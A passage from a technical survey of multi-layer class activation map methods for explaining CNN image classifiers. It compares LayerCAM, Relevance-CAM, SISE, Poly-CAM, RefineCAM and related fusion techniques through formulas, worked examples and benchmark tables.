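Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, gave every position its own weight, namely its own derivative if that is positive and zero otherwise:

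$$L^c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(x,y)}\right) A^k(x,y)\right).$$

In the fur example, LayerCAM's map for "cat" is 0.6 on the cat and 0 on the dog, and the map for "dog" is the reverse. LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in dropping the negative derivatives. In ResNet-50's last layer, LayerCAM amounts to CAM with negative weights clamped, as Bae and colleagues do.

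LayerCAM computes such a map at several depths and merges them, so that late layers supply the rough location and early layers the detail. Dong and colleagues tested a version that enlarges the maps from VGG-16's five stages and adds them up. Compared with using the last stage alone, this raised LayerCAM's mIoU from 26.14% to 30.83% but lowered Grad-CAM's from 25.31% to 21.57%. The two methods are less than one point apart at the last stage, so almost all of LayerCAM's advantage in the combined maps comes from the earlier layers.

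In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) quote the localisation results from the LayerCAM paper and add their own segmentation tests. A localisation again counts as correct only if VGG-16's top prediction has both the right class and the right box. For segmentation, they use ResNet-38, a classifier trained without outlines, and choose the best threshold for each method.

| Method | Localisation accuracy, ImageNet | mIoU, PASCAL VOC validation | mIoU, COCO validation |
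|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.6% | 42.83% | 26.17% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4% | 41.43% | 25.54% |
| LayerCAM | 47.2% | 52.34% | 31.43% |

The gain is larger for segmentation, where the exact outline matters, than for bounding boxes, but it depends on the threshold that separates object from background. When Cai and Abhayaratne averaged the PASCAL VOC score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, LayerCAM scored 26.35%, Grad-CAM 25.19% and plain CAM 26.40%. They explain that the layers often mark different positions as important, so only a few points in the merged map stay bright. At high thresholds, LayerCAM did worse than the older methods.

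Region-CAM fills the gaps between the highlighted points. It adds up the positive derivatives from several layers, groups positions with similar early-layer features and gives every position in a group the group's average. This raised the mIoU on PASCAL VOC validation to 58.43% at the best threshold and 37.67% on average. The method suits segmentation but is less reliable as an explanation, because a pixel may be bright only because it resembles its neighbours, even if the class score did not respond to it.

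Dong and colleagues argue that early layers can be useful without a separate weight for each position. They averaged derivatives as Grad-CAM does, but first set the negative ones and the lowest 20% of the positive ones to zero. With this change and all five stages, Grad-CAM reached 28.34% on PASCAL VOC, below LayerCAM. On photographs of defects in industrial surfaces, however, it reached 35.37%, compared with 28.92% for LayerCAM. A single weight per channel may be enough there because a scratch differs from its surroundings in local texture and the images contain no other kinds of object to confuse it with.

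### Relevance-CAM

In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) kept one weight per channel but replaced the gradients used to compute it. They argue that gradients become noisy and discontinuous as they travel back through a deep network, a problem known as shattered gradients, so their averages no longer identify the important channels.

Relevance-CAM takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer. If $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight to unit $j$, with negative weights set to zero, then the relevance of unit $i$ is

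$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j.$$

For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 may have three inputs with values 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1, 1 and −1. Their positive contributions are 2, 1 and 0, so they receive relevances of 4, 2 and 0. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

This rule alone tends to give similar results for every class in a picture. Relevance-CAM therefore starts with the target class's logit $S_c$ and gives each of the other $N-1$ classes a relevance of $-S_c/(N-1)$, which cancels the evidence that the classes share. The channel weight is the channel's total relevance at the target layer:

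$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y} R_k(x,y).$$

The remaining steps are standard, with one forward and one backward pass. Lee and colleagues say that Score-CAM is usually more than 500 times slower.

They compared the methods on ResNet-50 with 2,000 ImageNet validation images, measuring how well the bright part of each map overlapped with the object's bounding box:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Size of each map | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
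|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 56×56 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Stage 3 | 28×28 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Stage 4 | 14×14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Stage 5 | 7×7 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Relevance-CAM lost little accuracy in early layers, but their finer grids did not make it more accurate than it was in the last layer. Measuring accuracy against bounding boxes is crude, though, because a map scores no higher for following an object's outline.

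The decline is steeper when measured by Average Drop with the top half of the pixels kept. At stage 3, Average Drop was 74.91% for Grad-CAM and 39.02% for Relevance-CAM, compared with 23.13% and 21.53% at stage 5. Relevance-CAM's figure nearly doubles from stage 5 to stage 3, although Lee and colleagues describe the difference as small. On VGG-16 after the third pooling step, where the maps are also 28×28, Relevance-CAM's Average Drop was 72.25%, not far from Grad-CAM's 85.43%.

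These results help distinguish between two explanations for Grad-CAM's failure. Rebuffi and colleagues blame the use of the same weight at every position, while Lee and colleagues blame noisy gradients. Relevance-CAM also uses one weight per channel, so its much better results at stage 3 of ResNet-50 suggest that poor weights cause much of the problem there. Score-CAM, which also uses one weight per channel but no gradients, had an Average Drop of 56.59% at that stage. Better weights helped far less on VGG-16, which fits the view that its early channels respond to too many classes.

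In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the two as early as stage 2. Lee and colleagues conclude that even shallow layers can extract class-specific information. Since the method's weights apply to whole channels, they argue, the separation must already exist in the feature maps. They are right about this picture, but a channel that responds to stripes would separate the animals without being specific to zebras, because stripes differ from grey skin even at the scale of a few pixels. Their picture of a magpie on a rod supports this more modest reading. The map for "magpie" covered only the bird at stages 4 and 5, included part of the rod at stage 3, and clearly highlighted both at stage 2.

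### CAMERAS

Jalwana and colleagues reject the search for useful early layers. They argue that these layers are insensitive to class and that a user would have to choose among a huge number of combinations. They also point to evidence from Rebuffi and colleagues that merging layers can make maps worse, although in that study it improved the sum of products and selective NormGrad. Their method, CAMERAS, stays with the last convolutional layer and enlarges the image instead:

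1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000×1,000 pixels.
2. Run the network on each copy and discard any copy that changes the predicted class.
3. Enlarge the last layer's feature maps and gradients from each remaining copy to the size of the original image.
4. Average the feature maps over the copies, and average the gradients separately.
5. Multiply the two averages position by position, add up the channels and apply ReLU.

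With a 1,000×1,000-pixel image, ResNet-50's last layer has 32×32 cells instead of the usual 7×7. The maps for "chain-link fence" then highlight individual knots in the wire, which a 7×7 grid is too coarse to show. Averaging the gradients over several image sizes reduces their noise while still allowing different weights at different positions.

The improvement in the pointing game was large on ResNet-50 and small on VGG-16. The table gives the results for the harder images of each collection:

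| Method | PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.3% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| CAMERAS | 88.8% | 76.2% | 66.4% | 50.7% |

On ResNet-50, the extra resolution probably accounts for most of CAMERAS's gain. The separate gradients can hardly explain it, because they make no difference when the target layer is just before global average pooling. With that layer, CAMERAS reduces to CAM with sharper feature maps.

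Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies can only make the map more accurate, because less of it then comes from interpolation. This assumes that the feature maps from all sizes approximate the same true map, some better than others. But a network trained on images of ordinary size may respond differently to a dog more than four times as wide, since each cell then covers a smaller part of the animal. Checking that the predicted class stays the same does not show that the network used the same evidence. The largest copy also has about 20 times as many pixels as the original, so CAMERAS needs much more computation, though the user does not have to choose layers.

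## Fusing maps from several layers

A fusion method merges a coarse, class-specific map with finer maps that are less class-specific. The merging rule matters most where the maps disagree.

### Mean, maximum and product

Suppose a deep layer and a shallow layer each yield a saliency map with values between 0 and 1, enlarged to the same size. The deep map is bright over the object, and the shallow map is bright along edges of any kind. Four locations are enough to compare three simple rules:

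| | Edge of the object | Inside the object | Edge in the background | Plain background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shallow map | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The product acts as a logical AND, because a location stays bright only if both maps are bright there. The maximum acts as a logical OR and keeps the background edge at 0.7. With the mean, the background edge is almost as bright as the inside of the object.

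Multiplying the maps cannot restore an object that the deep map missed. If the third location is a second, smaller object that the deep layer barely responded to, its product is still 0.07, and it could not exceed 0.1 even if the shallow value were 1. Taking the maximum would preserve this object, but it would also preserve background edges, and nothing in the two maps distinguishes one from the other. The product also reduces the value inside the first object to 0.09, although the deep layer gave it 0.9.

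*Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019), the earliest method covered here, computes a Grad-CAM map at several layers and sums them to sharpen Grad-CAM, whose last-layer features lack detail about location. Dong and colleagues later found that this kind of sum made Grad-CAM worse at outlining objects. Later methods therefore changed how they compute the maps, how they merge them, or both.

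### SISE

Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation (SISE) scores feature maps as masks, like Score-CAM, but does so at several depths. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, describe four phases:

1. Run the image through the network and collect the feature maps from the last layer of each convolutional block, just before the grid shrinks.
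2. Run one backward pass and discard the maps that do not support the class.
3. Turn the remaining maps into masks, measure the class score for each masked image and combine the masks into one saliency map per layer.
4. Merge the layers' maps in a cascade, from the shallowest to the deepest.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues chose the layers for the first phase based on an earlier experiment with residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which shortcuts let signals bypass individual layers. Removing a single layer from such a network barely affected its accuracy unless that layer shrank the grid. From this, they infer that the ends of the blocks hold most of the information. For ResNet-50, they use five layers with 3,904 feature maps in total.

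In the second phase, SISE adds up the derivatives of the class score over each feature map. Let $g_k$ be this sum for map $k$. The method keeps the map if

$$g_k > \mu \max_j g_j .$$

The default, $\mu = 0$, keeps every map with a positive sum, which is about half of them. The gradient determines only which maps enter the next phase and does not affect their weights.

The third phase follows RISE, with one change. If $M_l$ is the set of masks from layer $l$ and $f_c$ the class score, the layer's saliency map is

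$$V_l(x,y) = \frac{1}{|M_l|}\sum_{m\in M_l} f_c(I\odot m)\,\frac{m(x,y)}{\sum_{x',y'} m(x',y')} .$$

The fraction divides each mask by its total brightness. Suppose two masks both produce a class score of 0.6, but one uncovers 100 pixels and the other 1,000. Each uncovered pixel gets 0.006 from the small mask and 0.0006 from the large one. Without this division, a mask that uncovers most of the picture would give its full score to every background pixel it uncovers.

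The fourth phase starts with the map of the shallowest layer, $E_1 = V_1$, and repeats two operations for each deeper layer:

$$E_l = (E_{l-1} + V_l)\odot B_l .$$

$B_l$ is a black and white version of $V_l$, thresholded with Otsu's method, a standard image-processing technique that separates the values into the two most distinct groups. In the four-location example, the two maps sum to 1.7, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The threshold on the deep map falls between 0.1 and 0.9, so the last two locations become 0. Rescaling gives 1, 0.59, 0 and 0.

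The cascade removes the background edge completely but keeps the inside of the object, which the plain product almost erases. Like the product, though, it cannot show an object that the deepest layer missed, because the last step multiplies everything by that layer's thresholded map.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested SISE on PASCAL VOC 2007, keeping the top 15% of pixels when they calculated Average Drop and Increase in Confidence. They compared it with other methods, including Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a separate mask for each image.

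| Method | ResNet-50: Average Drop | ResNet-50: Increase in Confidence | ResNet-50: share inside object | VGG-16: Average Drop | VGG-16: Increase in Confidence | VGG-16: share inside object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 35.80% | 36.58% | 60.08% | 49.47% | 31.08% | 55.44% |
| Score-CAM | 35.36% | 37.08% | 35.56% | 39.79% | 36.42% | 46.42% |
| RISE | 39.77% | 37.08% | 32.86% | 39.62% | 37.76% | 33.44% |
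| Extremal Perturbation | 39.38% | 34.27% | 63.24% | 43.90% | 32.65% | 61.19% |
| SISE | 30.92% | 40.22% | 66.08% | 38.40% | 37.96% | 60.54% |

SISE had the best Average Drop and Increase in Confidence on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but its lead over RISE on VGG-16 was small. How well its finer maps matched the annotated objects depended on the measure. When Sattarzadeh and colleagues compared the top 20% of pixels with these objects, SISE overlapped slightly less than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (31.37% against 32.16%) and slightly more on VGG-16 (27.79% against 26.52%). When they kept as many pixels as the object contains, SISE was ahead on both networks (61.59% against 60.25% on ResNet-50 and 55.68% against 51.7% on VGG-16). On photographs of steel defects, classified by the deeper ResNet-101, SISE's Average Drop was 61.06%, against 63.25% for RISE and 67.44% for Grad-CAM.

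It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fusion. Unlike Score-CAM, SISE also discards maps with negative gradients and divides each mask by its brightness, and either change could account for much of the larger share inside the object. Sattarzadeh and colleagues credit both changes as well as the use of several layers.

SISE took 9.21 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 26.08 seconds for RISE and 0.019 seconds for Grad-CAM. SISE spends most of that time running the masked images, so a stricter selection makes it faster. With $\mu = 0.3$ the time fell to 2.18 seconds and the maps changed only slightly at their boundaries. With $\mu = 0.5$ it fell to 0.65 seconds, but performance declined slightly.

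### Ada-SISE

Sudhakar, Sattarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Ada-SISE*, let the method choose $\mu$ separately for each layer and image. They noticed that many of the feature maps with a positive gradient have only a tiny one. Ada-SISE divides the positive gradients by the largest and applies Otsu's method to the results. For a split into a low and a high group, with shares $p_L$ and $p_H$ of the maps and mean gradients $m_L$ and $m_H$, Otsu's criterion is

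$$p_L\,p_H\,(m_H - m_L)^2 ,$$

and the best threshold is the one that makes this largest. For gradients of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the criterion is 0.16 if the high group contains the last two, 0.09 if it contains the last three and 0.07 if it contains only the last one. Ada-SISE would keep two maps. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the roles of the shares and the means. Taken literally, it would always give a split into equal halves a value of zero.)

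On ResNet-50, the automatic threshold removed about a third of the masks that SISE would have used, most of them from the last stage:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Maps available | Kept by SISE | Kept by Ada-SISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 31 | 26 |
| Stage 2 | 256 | 130 | 114 |
| Stage 3 | 512 | 262 | 179 |
| Stage 4 | 1,024 | 515 | 420 |
| Stage 5 | 2,048 | 1,008 | 551 |
| All | 3,904 | 1,946 | 1,290 |

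Discarding maps cut the time per image from 9.21 to 6.29 seconds on ResNet-50 and from 5.96 to 4.23 seconds on VGG-16. Average Drop stayed at 30.92% on ResNet-50 and rose from 38.40% to 38.87% on VGG-16, while the other scores improved by about half a point or less, so the discarded maps evidently contributed little.

SISE with a fixed $\mu$ of 0.3 was almost three times as fast as Ada-SISE on the same type of graphics processor, so the automatic threshold discards fewer feature maps. Sudhakar and colleagues argue that a hand-tuned value would depend on the images used to tune it and could fail on new ones. They did not test this, but with their method the user does not have to choose a value.

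### Poly-CAM

Poly-CAM works in the opposite direction. It starts with the deepest map and uses each earlier layer to sharpen it. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, wanted fine maps without the noise of gradients, so all weights come from masked images. If $C_l$ is the usual weighted sum of the feature maps of layer $l$ after ReLU, and $L$ is the last layer, the method computes

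$$P_L = C_L, \qquad P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(C_l)\odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1}),$$

where $\mathrm{up}$ enlarges the deeper map to the grid of layer $l$. The operation LNorm, short for local normalisation, divides the shallow map into blocks, each the size of one cell in the deeper map, and divides every value by the mean of its block.

In the four-location example, suppose the first two locations belong to one deep cell and the last two to another. The shallow values 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.45, so LNorm turns them into 1.78 and 0.22. Multiplying by the deep value of 0.9 gives 1.6 and 0.2. The other block becomes 0.175 and 0.025. The two blocks still average 0.9 and 0.1, exactly as in the deep map. The shallow layer has only moved the brightness around within each block. (Poly-CAM enlarges maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring blocks, so in practice the averages match only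 approximately.)

This differs from a plain product when a shallow layer responds weakly to an important region. If the first two shallow values were 0.08 and 0.01, the plain product would shrink tenfold, to 0.072 and 0.009, but LNorm would still give 1.78 and 0.22. When Englebert and colleagues left out the normalisation, their example maps concentrated on a few high-contrast details, such as eyes and beaks, and did not highlight other parts of the animal.

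Poly-CAM has three variants, which differ in the channel weight. With $H$ the feature map enlarged and rescaled to serve as a mask, the weights are

$$w^+ = P_c(I\odot H),$$
$$w^- = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(P_c(I) - P_c(I\odot(1-H))\big),$$
$$w^{\pm} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(P_c(I) + P_c(I\odot H) - P_c(I\odot(1-H))\big).$$

The first is Score-CAM's weight with a baseline score of zero. The second measures how far the probability falls when the mask hides the region, and the third combines both tests. The earlier example of a dog's head and tail helps to compare them. Assume that the full image has a probability of 1:

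| Role of the region | Only the region visible | Region hidden | $w^+$ | $w^-$ | $w^{\pm}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head or tail is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head and tail are both necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Region is irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined weight detects the region in both relevant cases, whereas each single test misses one. In real photographs, the variants mostly highlighted the same things. The main difference was that the $w^-$ variant highlighted more of the surroundings. In a picture of a barn in front of mountains, for example, it highlighted part of a mountain for the class "barn". Englebert and colleagues suggest that context alone does not make an image recognisable, but that removing it from a complete image weakens the prediction.

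The maps were tested on 2,000 ImageNet validation images with insertion and deletion, both using a blurred image as the background. On ResNet-50, Poly-CAM with the combined weight had an insertion score of 0.67 and a deletion score of 0.28. RISE had the same scores, while Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both had 0.65 and 0.31. On VGG-16, Poly-CAM's scores were 0.61 and 0.15, compared with 0.62 and 0.18 for RISE and 0.58 and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. These are modest improvements on the older activation maps.

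The next table shows, layer by layer, where the improvement comes from. Each figure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Poly-CAM's figures use the named stage and all deeper ones, while the single-layer figures use only the named stage. All use the combined weight.

| Stage | VGG-16: Poly-CAM | VGG-16: single layer | ResNet-50: Poly-CAM | ResNet-50: single layer |
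|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

On VGG-16, merging layers helps, and nearly all of the gain comes from adding stage 4. On ResNet-50, stage 4 alone scores 0.39, the same as the fusion of all five layers. Englebert and colleagues conclude that combining layers works better than using early layers in isolation. This holds for the earliest layers, but a ResNet-50 user who cares only about these two metrics could use stage 4 without fusion.

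Two hand-picked examples illustrate a practical use of the finer grid that the insertion and deletion metrics hardly capture. In an X-ray of a broken bone, an ordinary class activation map covered a large area around the fracture, whereas Poly-CAM highlighted the bone fragment and the irregular edge of the bone. In a photograph of a bakery that VGG-16 had labelled "strawberry", Poly-CAM highlighted a small object that looks like a strawberry.

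Poly-CAM requires a lot of computation. Each of its first two variants needs one forward pass per channel, and the third, which uses the combined weight, needs two. For ResNet-50's 3,904 channels, the third variant takes about 7,800 passes, roughly as many as RISE with 8,000 masks and four times as many as SISE.

### Zoom-CAM

*Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) avoids this extra computation by using gradients. Like LayerCAM, it gives every position its own weight. It computes a map for each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, rescales and enlarges the maps, and takes the maximum at each location rather than the mean, which blurred the result.

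Taking the maximum across layers can bring back small objects that vanish before the last layer, which was the purpose of the method. It can also bring back noise, because each map is rescaled to a maximum of 1. The brightest spot in each of the 13 layers therefore ends up close to 1 in the final map, no matter how little that layer had to do with the class.

Shi and colleagues wanted to use the maps as training labels for object detectors and segmentation networks, so they tested how well the maps located and outlined objects. On the ImageNet validation images, the localisation error with one guess fell from 61.95% with Grad-CAM to 59.11% with Zoom-CAM. The last layer was the best single layer, and adding the second-to-last brought most of the improvement. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the overlap with the true outlines was 38.8% for Zoom-CAM, compared with 38.2% for Score-CAM and 37.1% for Grad-CAM.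 A segmentation network trained on labels from Zoom-CAM reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for labels from CAM.

The Zoom-CAM paper left faithfulness for future work, but Englebert and colleagues later included the method in their comparison. On VGG-16 it scored 0.60 for insertion and 0.14 for deletion, a difference of 0.46, the same as Poly-CAM's. Zoom-CAM needs a single backward pass, while Poly-CAM with the combined weight needs almost 3,000 forward passes. On ResNet-50, Zoom-CAM's difference was slightly lower than Poly-CAM's, at 0.37 against 0.39. Englebert and colleagues also found its maps visually noisier.

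### Iterated Integrated Attributions

Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) involves several layers without adding up their maps. It extends Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path of images, as Integrated Grad-CAM does. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, apply the same idea inside the network. Their version with two integrals, IIA2, works as follows on a CNN:

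1. Create 10 versions of the image, from a faint one to the original.
2. Run each version through the network up to the last convolutional layer.
3. For each of the 10 results, create 10 versions of the feature maps, moving from each channel's minimum to its actual values.
4. For each of these 100 versions, multiply the feature maps by the gradient of the class score.
5. Average the products over the 10 feature-map versions, multiply by the channels' rise above their minimum and average over the 10 images.
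6. Average over the channels and enlarge the result.

Adding a third integral, over the second-to-last layer, gives IIA3, which uses 1,000 versions. The number of gradient computations grows as $n^{\beta}$ for $n$ steps and $\beta$ integrals. Graphics processors can handle many versions at once, which reduces the running time but not the amount of computation.

The general formula allows any selection of layers, but a network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible selections, so Barkan and colleagues chose the image and the last one or two layers. In both versions the final map has the same grid as the last layer, so the earlier layers affect its values but not its resolution.

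Like LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM, the formula also counts the strength of a response twice, in steps 4 and 5. This concentrates the map, but its cells no longer add up to the class score, unlike those in plain Integrated Gradients. Barkan and colleagues report that IIA outperformed existing methods on explanation and segmentation tests, for both CNNs and vision transformers.

### RefineCAM

RefineCAM is the plain product from the four-location example, applied to all layers from a chosen one to the deepest. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, designed it as an add-on for any method that can produce a map at each layer:

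$$L_l^{\text{Refine}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L_{l'} .$$

Every map is first enlarged to the size of the image, and the result is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Domeniconi and colleagues describe the product as a fuzzy logical AND and note that it cannot recover an important region that the original maps left out.

RefineCAM was tested on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer CNN, and Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer whose grid shrinks from stage to stage. The table gives ARCC scores, which combine a pixel-removal test with measures of a map's stability and compactness, and higher scores are better. In each cell, the first figure is for the method alone and the second is for the method with RefineCAM.

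| Base method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

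On the three CNNs, RefineCAM improved every method except Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients. Guided Grad-CAM's maps are already sparse, so multiplying several of them may leave too little of the map. On Swin-Tiny, RefineCAM made four of the five methods worse and cut ShapleyCAM's score by two thirds.

Scores vary widely between images. For Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18, the standard deviation was 0.29 without RefineCAM and 0.31 with it, about twice the average gain of 0.14. With 1,000 images, an average gain of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a poor guide to how RefineCAM will affect any particular map.

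The baseline is a more serious limitation. Domeniconi and colleagues ran all the base methods on the shallowest stage of each network, where most of them work badly and hardly anyone uses them. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and ShapleyCAM normally use the last convolutional layer. The results therefore show that deep layers can clean up a noisy shallow map, but not that the product is better than the ordinary last-layer map, which is one of the factors in the product and may supply most of the improvement.

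ARCC also favors the product somewhat, because one part of the metric scores maps higher when they have little highlighted area. In the four-location example, the average brightness after rescaling is 0.30 for the product, 0.48 for the mean and 0.69 for the maximum.

### Comparing fusion operators

Domeniconi and colleagues also compared the product with two other operators, using 100 ImageNet images and the same four networks. The geometric mean is the $N$-th root of the product of $N$ maps. The inverse exponential mean averages $e^{1/x}$ over the maps, then takes the reciprocal of the average's natural logarithm. Small values of $x$ dominate this average, so the result is close to the minimum (0.107 for values of 0.9 and 0.1).

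| Base method | Inverse exponential mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| LayerCAM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The product was best for four of the five methods, and the geometric mean was best for Guided Grad-CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that the product filters noise more effectively because it is closer to a strict AND. But the geometric mean is a root of the product, and taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so both rank them identically. Any test that depends only on the ranking, including insertion, deletion and the pixel-removal part of ARCC, must give the same result for both. The product's lead over the geometric mean comes entirely from the other two parts of ARCC, which depend on the pixel values.

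All three operators also behave like an AND. The comparison leaves out the ordinary mean and the maximum, so it cannot show whether an AND is the right kind of rule.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* evaluates maps merged by a weighted average, keeping this fusion rule fixed while varying the weights inside each map. To compute those weights, the method arranges a layer's gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, each pairing a spatial layout with a combination of channels. The method keeps only the one to three strongest patterns, so each channel gets a weight that varies from place to place. The control method also decomposes the gradients but then averages them to one weight per channel.

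The table shows how often the brightest pixel lay on the target. The tumours in the brain scans cover 3.3% of the image on average, while the objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs cover 44%. The networks were two sizes of EfficientNet, another family of CNNs.

| Weights | Layers | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | Deepest only | 20.49% | 90.01% |
| One per channel | Two, averaged | 18.74% | 90.51% |
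| One per position | Deepest only | 25.84% | 91.15% |
| One per position | Two, averaged | 43.31% | 94.72% |

Averaging two layers gave no improvement with one weight per channel, but raised the hit rate on tumours by 17.5 points with one weight per position. Rebuffi and colleagues and Dong and colleagues had also found, using other methods, that merging layers helps only if the earlier maps already distinguish between places with similar texture. The extra computing time was small, at 944 milliseconds per image compared with 916 for Grad-CAM.

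Fusion improved the maps' placement, but its effect on their faithfulness was mixed. On 180 brain scans, it raised the insertion score only from 0.845 to 0.847 and worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510. *SVD-Fusion CAM* attributes the worse deletion score to the test, because deleting scattered pixels from a scan produces an image unlike any the network has seen. On the photographs, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.353 to 0.349.

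### Choosing the layers

The same work proposes a rule for when a second layer is worthwhile. A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about

$$n_l = \rho\,H_l W_l$$

cells of a layer whose grid measures $H_l\times W_l$. Since the brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell, no choice of weights can put it on a narrow target that falls between two centres. A target that spans two cells in each direction always contains a centre, so the rule is to add a finer layer if the target occupies fewer than about four cells. For ResNet-50's 7×7 grid, that means targets smaller than about 8% of the image.

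Tumours of the pituitary gland, for example, cover 1.4% of a scan, which is 0.9 of a cell on the deepest grid (8×8) and 12.7 cells on a 30×30 grid. Adding the finer grid raised the hit rate for these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%. On the photographs, fusion added 21.4 points for objects covering less than 5% of the image but only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. For large objects, it also reduced the share of the map inside the box. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that fusion goes from helping to harming when an object covers between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four.

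The rule is useful when the target's size is known in advance, as it often is in medical imaging. However, it is based on the size of the annotated object, and the network may rely on evidence that is smaller, larger or elsewhere.

SSG-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, computes its maps from smoothed second-order gradients and uses differential evolution to select the best layers and fuse them. Differential evolution keeps a pool of candidate solutions, combines them to create new ones and retains whichever score better. Users no longer have to choose layers by hand, but the search adds computation and needs a score to optimise, so they must decide what counts as a good map.

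Most other settings are still chosen by convention or by trial and error. SISE and Poly-CAM use five layers of VGG-16, Zoom-CAM uses 13, and SVD-Fusion CAM uses two layers of its networks. The weights in SVD-Fusion CAM's average were chosen with the help of annotated images, and they are equal for the brain scans but one third and two thirds for the photographs.

Rescaling each map before fusion gives every layer the same maximum, so fusing the maps by mean or maximum treats a layer with hardly any evidence for the class like one with a great deal. A product is less sensitive to this rescaling, because multiplying one of the maps by a constant makes no difference after the final rescaling. But a product depends heavily on the number of layers. If one location has a value of 0.9 in every map and another has 0.7, the first is 1.3 times as bright as the second in a single map and 3.5 times as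 bright in the product of five.

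## Training a module to combine the feature maps of a fixed network

SISE and Poly-CAM compute new channel weights for every image, which can take thousands of forward passes. Another approach is to freeze the network being explained and train a module on many images to turn the network's feature maps into saliency maps for all classes. Explaining a new image then takes one forward pass.

### Early mask networks

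Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained an early module of this kind. It combined feature maps from four scales of a frozen ResNet-50 into a mask for a requested class. They wanted the classifier to recognise the class from the highlighted region alone, and to fail when that region was removed.

Training raised two problems that later methods also had to address. When Dabkowski and Gal requested only the correct class, the module learned to ignore the request and always mask the dominant object. They therefore requested a wrong class 30% of the time and penalised any highlighted area in those cases. The second problem is that a mask can cause a misclassification without hiding anything. In one example, a mask with barely visible effects stopped the classifier from recognising a tabby cat.

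Dabkowski and Gal used ResNet-50's feature maps even when explaining AlexNet or GoogLeNet. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019) instead takes the module's input features from the network being explained. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) found that the top layers of the classifier were enough.

### L-CAM: one learned weight per channel and class

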